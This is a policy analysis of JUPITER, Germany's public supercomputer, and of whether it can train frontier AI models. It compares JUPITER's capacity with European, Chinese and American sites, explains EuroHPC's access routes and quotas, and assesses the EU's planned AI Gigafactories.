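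Lippert's claim is easier to defend if competing means training a good model rather than the biggest one. The Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, one of the best open models of its time, in December 2024. It reported that the main training took about 2.8 million GPU-hours on Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links for the Chinese market. JUPITER has enough chips to supply that many hours in five days. Although DeepSeek's figure leaves out earlier experiments, it shows that a skilled team could do internationally important work on a machine of JUPITER's size. But Alps could have supplied the same hours in eleven days, so JUPITER wasn't the first machine that could compete in this sense.

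Lambrecht went further in the Helmholtz interview, saying that Germany and Europe would for the first time be able to train "the largest AI models" independently, and that JUPITER let Europe compete with the United States and China "on an equal footing". The figures contradict both claims. A two-year training run is not practical when competitors release new models every few months, and one American site already had 13 times JUPITER's capacity when JUPITER was inaugurated.

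Major European initiatives had already trained their own large language models before JUPITER, although Lambrecht also said that they could now do so for the first time. Handelsblatt reported in its article on the inauguration that the French start-up Mistral trained its first model on Leonardo, an Italian public supercomputer, and that Hugging Face used the French machine Jean Zay for its model Bloom. Bloom came out in 2022 with 176 billion parameters, so the ministry was also wrong to say that JUPITER makes models above 100 billion parameters possible in Europe for the first time.

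### Private clusters in Europe

JUPITER is no longer clearly Europe's largest AI machine. Epoch AI estimates that a data centre in Sines, Portugal, reached 32,000 H100-equivalents in April 2026, about 1.4 times JUPITER. It is projected to reach 470,000 in September 2027, or 20 times JUPITER. The British company Nscale owns the computing equipment, but the customer is Microsoft, an American company.

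Mistral and Deutsche Telekom are more relevant to the sovereignty debate, because both are European companies offering computing power to European customers. Mistral announced in 2025 that its data centre near Paris would start with 18,000 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips. Bas and Acelas use a figure of 2.25 petaflops in FP16 for a Blackwell GPU. At that speed, Mistral's 18,000 chips would have about 1.7 times the AI performance of JUPITER, which has more chips. Deutsche Telekom's industrial AI cloud in Munich, which opened in early 2026, has about 10,000 Blackwell GPUs. It is probably less powerful than JUPITER, because it would need all its GPUs to run at 2.25 petaflops to be about equal, and some are slower models.

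All of these machines use Nvidia chips. European companies can match or exceed JUPITER's size with private money, but none has yet done so with European processors.

### China's own chips

China has bigger AI sites than JUPITER but none known to match the largest American ones. Epoch AI estimates that Alibaba's data centre in Zhangbei reached about 130,000 H100-equivalents in January 2026, 5.5 times JUPITER's capacity. Chinese operators may well have larger sites that outsiders have not identified, since most of the facilities that Epoch AI tracks are in the United States.

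China's best-known alternative to Nvidia is Huawei's Ascend series. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system, from 2025, links 384 Ascend 910C chips. Outside estimates give it about 300 petaflops in FP16 and a power draw of about 560 kilowatts. That is roughly 780 teraflops per chip, or 79% of the speed of JUPITER's chips. The gap in energy efficiency is larger, as CloudMatrix needs about 1.9 kilowatts per petaflop, more than twice as much as JUPITER. Matching JUPITER's FP16 speed with this design would take about 30,000 chips and around 43 megawatts, compared with JUPITER's 20.

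Other Chinese developers are taking the same approach. Z.ai, an AI company on a US trade blacklist, has finished a one-gigawatt data centre that uses only Chinese chips and has switched on part of it, according to a report described in *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center* (James, 2026). One gigawatt is about 50 times JUPITER's connected load. If the full site delivered as much computing per watt as Huawei's system, it would have roughly 23 times JUPITER's AI computing power. For now, Z.ai runs several clusters of 10,000 chips each. Each cluster would have about a third of JUPITER's FP16 speed if its chips matched the 910C.

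Chinese-designed chips such as Huawei's Ascend protect Chinese developers against a future American refusal to sell, a protection JUPITER lacks. But these chips are not fully independent of foreign suppliers. When the analysis firm TechInsights took Ascend 910C chips apart in 2025, it found silicon from TSMC in Taiwan and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea. Developers who switch to Ascend also have to move their programs from Nvidia's CUDA to Huawei's software.

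Chinese companies accept these costs partly because American export rules leave them little choice, while JUPITER's owners could still buy Nvidia's better chip. No European company was selling an AI training chip in the class of the 910C. If one had been, JUPITER's owners would have had to pay for about twice the electricity to get the same speed, or settle for about half the speed on the same power supply.

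## Can a shared public supercomputer train frontier AI models?

JUPITER could train a language model on the scale of GPT-4 in about a month, but under its rules one team is very unlikely to get the whole machine for that long. A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models of its time, and training one in 2026 takes far more computing than GPT-4 did. JUPITER is much better suited to small and medium-sized models, and the models European teams are known to have trained on it so far are those sizes.

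### How a team gets time

The Gauss Centre for Supercomputing, an alliance of Germany's three national centres, allocates half of JUPITER's computing time, and EuroHPC allocates the other half, according to slides from the Jülich Supercomputing Centre. Both choose projects by peer review and do not charge them.

A team picks an access route that fits its project and writes a proposal. For the largest EuroHPC allocations, it has to show that it needs that much computing and can use it, according to LUMI's *EuroHPC JU Extreme Scale Access call*. On the scientific routes, other scientists then judge the research. A successful team gets a budget of node-hours (one node for one hour, or four GPU-hours on JUPITER), copies its data to Jülich and submits its programs to a queue, where each waits until enough nodes are free.

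Lambrecht told Helmholtz that companies can apply in the same way as universities, but their projects must be innovative and they must publish the results. Those conditions are reasonable for free public computing, though a company training a commercial model may not want to accept them. Handelsblatt reports that Jülich reserves up to 25% of the computing time for innovation projects, including at least 5% for purely commercial use, and that there is a cap on each application.

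EuroHPC also has faster access routes for industrial AI. The table's review times for scientific projects come from Pelegrin (2026), a EuroHPC presentation, and those for companies come from *The European Union's AI Factories* (2025), a policy brief by the Berlin think tank interface. The sizes for AI for Science and Playground are 2025 figures from IT4I's *Access to the EuroHPC JU supercomputers* (2025).

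| Route | Meant for | Allocation | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | Large scientific projects | 12 months | 4 months |
| Extreme Scale | Very large, high-impact projects | 12 months | 6 months |
| AI for Science | Scientific AI projects | 20,000–90,000 node-hours | 1 month |
| Playground | Companies new to supercomputers | 5,000 GPU-hours | 2 working days |
| Fast Lane | Start-ups and smaller firms with experience | Up to 50,000 GPU-hours, at most 3 months | 4 working days |
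| Large Scale | Companies with large AI projects | Over 50,000 GPU-hours, 3 to 12 months | 10 working days |

The Extreme Scale call, which includes JUPITER, had deadlines on 27 April and 19 October 2026. A team that applied in October can expect an answer around April 2027.

These routes cover EuroHPC's machines in general, but JUPITER has not been open through all of them. EuroHPC JU's page for small development projects listed the JUPITER Booster as "currently unavailable". Germany's Gauss Centre ran a separate competition for JUPITER time to develop new generative AI models, according to Scientific Computing World's *GCS calls for “Gauss AI compute competition”*.

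### How much time one project can get

In 2024 Bas and Acelas gave three reasons why EuroHPC's machines were unlikely to help European companies train frontier models. The machines would be too small compared with those of the big technology companies, industry would get too little time on them, and Europe's leading AI companies already had computing power elsewhere. The gap in size has widened since.

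Their argument about industry's share rested on rules from December 2023, which set aside up to 20% of the time on suitable machines for AI and data-intensive projects. EuroHPC has since become more generous. Its newer policy allows up to 30% of its share for industrial AI alone, free of charge for start-ups and smaller companies, according to the ADR Association (2025). EuroHPC controls half of JUPITER's time, so 30% of its share is 15% of the machine, or about 31 million GPU-hours a year. (Jülich's figure of 25% presumably also includes time from the German half.)

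A training run the size of GPT-4's would take about 16 million GPU-hours on JUPITER, half of that yearly quota. This would be possible in principle, but EuroHPC would have to turn away many other companies to train one model that would have been state of the art in 2023. A run the size of Grok 4's would take 13 years of the quota.

Normal allocations are far smaller. The upper limit of 90,000 node-hours for AI for Science equals about 15 hours of the whole Booster. Wood (2025) reports in *The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking* that EuroHPC had awarded 145 million node-hours to 2,334 projects by October 2025. That averages about 62,000 node-hours per project, or under 11 hours of JUPITER. The average covers very different machines, many of them without GPUs, but it shows that EuroHPC divides its computing time among many projects. Bas and Acelas think that concentrating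 this time on a few companies might conflict with EuroHPC's purpose of widening access to supercomputers. EuroHPC could change the percentages again, but giving most of a research machine to one company would be hard to justify.

### Whether start-ups can get in quickly

Jörg Bienert, president of Germany's AI industry association, told Handelsblatt that the procedure for JUWELS, Jülich's previous large machine, had been cumbersome and that the only language model trained there was a small one. He probably meant Teuken-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model that Fraunhofer IAIS helped develop. Dennis Dickmann co-founded Seedbox AI, a Stuttgart start-up that trains specialised models at the city's public supercomputing centre for customers such as Porsche and Trumpf. He said that getting access, moving the data and starting the training took much longer there than with Amazon's cloud, and that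 "speed is more important than the price per GPU-hour".

EuroHPC's fast routes address part of this problem well. EuroHPC JU's *Fast Lane Access to AI factories* promises approval within four working days, which is quick for a public body. But these routes already existed when Dickmann spoke in September 2025, so approval was probably not his only problem. A company still has to move its data and adapt its software, and then its jobs wait in the queue. A cloud customer can pay to avoid most of this. The interface brief concludes that AI Factories, the EU-supported centres that offer AI developers computing time and help, suit research and medium-sized models but cannot boost commercial AI across the EU at scale.

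Fast Lane's limit of 50,000 GPU-hours is about two hours of the whole Booster. At 35% utilisation, that is enough to train a seven-billion-parameter model on about 1.5 trillion tokens, but real projects can need far more. *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026) reports that *Lucie 7B*, a French open model of that size, took 574,564 GPU-hours on the public Jean Zay machine for about 2.3 trillion tokens. If that figure covers only the final run, utilisation was around 5%. Fast Lane's limit is generous for a start-up that wants to adapt an existing model to its own data, which takes much less computing.

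JAIF, the JUPITER AI Factory, is Jülich's main reply to complaints about access. It started with about €55 million from EuroHPC, the federal government and the states of North Rhine-Westphalia and Hesse, according to Fraunhofer IAIS's *Europe’s AI Booster*. Its partners include RWTH Aachen University and two Fraunhofer institutes, and Bienert's association is an associated partner. JAIF offers users training, individual advice and help with preparing data and improving models. Peter Sarlin, the head of Silo AI, which trained its open models on LUMI, told Handelsblatt that success depends not only on hardware but also on easy access, good user support and links between talent and companies. His view as a satisfied user of a public machine balances Dickmann's, although the two largely agree on what start-ups need.

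JAIF also includes JARVIS, a cloud platform for inference, which means running a finished model. A supercomputer with a job queue suits this poorly because a chatbot has to respond whenever someone uses it. JARVIS would let a start-up train a model on JUPITER and then host it in Jülich for users. Handelsblatt expected JARVIS to be ready in mid-2026. In October 2026, Fraunhofer FIT described it as part of what JAIF offers but gave no opening date or size.

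### What sharing does to a training run

On a shared machine, other users' jobs compete for the network links that a training run depends on, and the slowest exchange between GPUs holds up the rest. In *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy* (2026), Raffi, Pasquali and colleagues measured this effect on JUPITER and three other European supercomputers. Their test program sends the same messages between GPUs as real training, but replaces the calculations with timed pauses.

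Raffi and colleagues reserved 2,400 GPUs on JUPITER and also ran tests through the ordinary queue. For several methods of splitting a large model across GPUs, efficiency fell to around 75% as they added more GPUs, while the other machines typically stayed above 80%. In a test with the communication pattern of a 70-billion-parameter model on 224 GPUs, competing jobs slowed training by about 15% on average. Placing four of the job's nodes at each network switch reduced the slowdown to 5%. Some eight-GPU jobs ran up to 23.6 times slower, but the researchers attribute much of the variation in these small jobs to measurement noise.

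A loss of 5 to 25% is expensive, but it would not stop anyone from training a large model. The quotas are a much bigger obstacle. JUPITER's slow completion has also limited access. *4D Parallelism Unlocks Exascale Bayesian Neural Networks for High-Fidelity Atmospheric Modeling* described the machine as still finishing its build-up phase a year after the inauguration.

Supercomputing centres also have to learn to support this kind of work. The Apertus team had to turn Alps from a scientific supercomputer into what *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* calls a resilient machine-learning platform. Much of that work was in software and operations, so JSC can learn from it.

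### What European teams have trained on public machines

At least two language models were trained partly on JUPITER. TildeOpen, from the Latvian company Tilde, has more than 30 billion parameters and was trained on LUMI and JUPITER, according to interface. The French start-up Lingua Custodia trained its Dragon LLM on Leonardo and JUPITER. Lippert's slides, in Regione Emilia-Romagna's *AI Factories and High Performance Computing*, describe Dragon as a "frugal" model for European languages but don't give its size or any test results. Both projects also used another supercomputer, so neither shows what JUPITER can do alone.

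JUPITER's best-documented AI project is a scientific one, the atmospheric model in the 4D parallelism paper. The project had access to most of the machine, yet one of the model's main JUPITER configurations has only about 2.4 billion parameters. Scientific models can be computationally demanding even when they are smaller than chatbot models, so parameter counts alone understate this work. Lippert's slides also include a simulation of hydrogen flames by JAIF, TU Darmstadt and Siemens Energy, which is closer to how industry has traditionally used supercomputers.

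European language-model projects often combine time on several public machines. *It's All Training* (2026) acknowledges time on Jean Zay and an Extreme Scale allocation on MareNostrum 5 in Barcelona for the project "Powerful LLMs made in Europe". This gives researchers more computing than one centre might spare, but they have to adapt their software to each machine.

Older and smaller machines have produced larger models than JUPITER has so far, including Bloom (176 billion parameters) and Apertus (70 billion). But model size is a crude measure of a training run, because the computation required also depends on the amount of training text. By the usual rule of thumb, Bloom's training took only about 4 × 10^23 operations, while Apertus, trained on about 15 trillion tokens, took roughly 6 × 10^24.

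Neither reached 10^25 operations, the threshold that *Built for Purpose?* (Sieker, 2025) uses for large models. By October 2025, developers worldwide had trained 36 models above it, and the only two from Europe were Mistral's. JUPITER could perform 10^25 operations in about two weeks, so a European public project could cross the threshold if it were given that much computing time, though it would still be well behind the frontier.

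Mistral's history supports the third argument by Bas and Acelas, that leading companies will look elsewhere. It started on Leonardo, then turned to Microsoft's cloud and later to its own data centre. Aleph Alpha, then Germany's best-known language-model company, also worked with the American computer maker HPE. A public machine can still be very useful to a company that doesn't yet have much money. Bas and Acelas recommend concentrating on these smaller users, researchers and auditors, which EuroHPC's Playground and Fast Lane routes partly do.

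### The AI Gigafactories

The EU's answer to the lack of scale is a new type of site, the AI Gigafactory. Holger Hoos told Handelsblatt that JUPITER was a foundation for an innovation ecosystem, but that a truly competitive ecosystem needed a gigafactory, partly to give industry easier access to large amounts of computing. This fits the evidence on JUPITER's quotas, since a research machine can't give a company a large share of its computing time for months without leaving too little for its other users.

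EuroHPC opened a call for up to seven gigafactories on 30 July 2026. Four would have at least 75,000 advanced AI chips each and three at least 100,000, according to Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026). A site with 100,000 chips as fast as Nvidia's Blackwell would have nearly ten times JUPITER's AI computing power. It could complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in about two and a half months, compared with two years on JUPITER. That would make training at recent frontier scale feasible, although Colossus 2 is already more than six times as powerful as such a site.

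Private companies would pay for most of the AI gigafactories. The EU and member states would commit in advance to buying computing time, which gives investors some guaranteed income. EuroHPC JU expects more than €20 billion in private investment, according to *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026). Of the €30 billion headline total, the EU has firmly committed only about €1 billion, as Stan (2026) points out in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*. If member states match that €1 billion, each of the seven sites would get under €300 million of public money, about the price of JUPITER's hardware contract. Each gigafactory would cost at least €4–5 billion. A further €4 billion from the EU depends on its next long-term budget.

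The gigafactory timetable has already slipped. The deadline for bids moved from 12 November to 3 December after none had come in, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). The absence of bids was weak evidence of a lack of interest, since consortia often submit large bids at the last moment. On 5 November EuroHPC postponed the deadline for one of the call's two parts again, to 4 February 2027, because member states needed more time to approve their budgets, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). The other part closed on 3 December. EuroHPC planned to choose the winners in early 2027 and have the sites running within 18 months, so they are unlikely to open before the second half of 2028.

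#### Who would use them

The strongest objection is that Europe may not have enough customers. Sieker finds that only leading AI labs generate the very large workloads that gigafactories were meant to attract, and Mistral is the only such lab in Europe. He recommends serving many smaller customers instead. Julia Hess of interface told Science|Business that gigafactories would then compete with specialised cloud companies that already rent out GPUs by the hour. She said the original goal of training frontier models in them "was never very realistic".

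The European Commission replied that 76 groups had expressed interest, proposing 60 sites in 16 countries. This doesn't answer the objection, because the groups were making non-binding offers to help build gigafactories. Signed contracts with future users would be much better evidence, and the call does ask bidders to show customer commitments. In the same article, Kyosovska also doubted that more computing would keep producing better models. AI's rapid progress in 2026 has weakened that doubt, but it has not led to more frontier labs in Europe.

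Industry's enthusiasm also looks uneven among the known bidders, although EuroHPC describes the gigafactories as "led by industry". Lockwood reports that Nokia leads a consortium of Finland, Estonia and Latvia bidding for a site beside LUMI. The state of Bavaria, rather than a company, leads a bid for a site near Schweinfurt, and a Romanian bid has no clear industrial leader.

#### Who would control them

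If European demand is too small, American companies could use the spare capacity. Zuzanna Warso, in Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026), points out that the call allows hyperscalers to be anchor customers, the large early users that make a site profitable. They could run their own services on their part of the site, possibly exempt from the overall sovereignty conditions. American investors could also provide much of the funding, as they already do for other European data centres.

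The call requires the company coordinating a gigafactory to be under EU control and the site to be in the EU. The operator may not subcontract core technical work to non-EU companies, and bidders must plan for a European-controlled software stack by the fourth year. These rules would give Europe more control than it has over an ordinary American cloud data centre. But an operator that depends on one or two hyperscalers for most of its income will find it hard to refuse their demands, including demands for a larger share of the machine. JUPITER's public owners don't have this problem because they don't need to sell computing time to pay for the machine.
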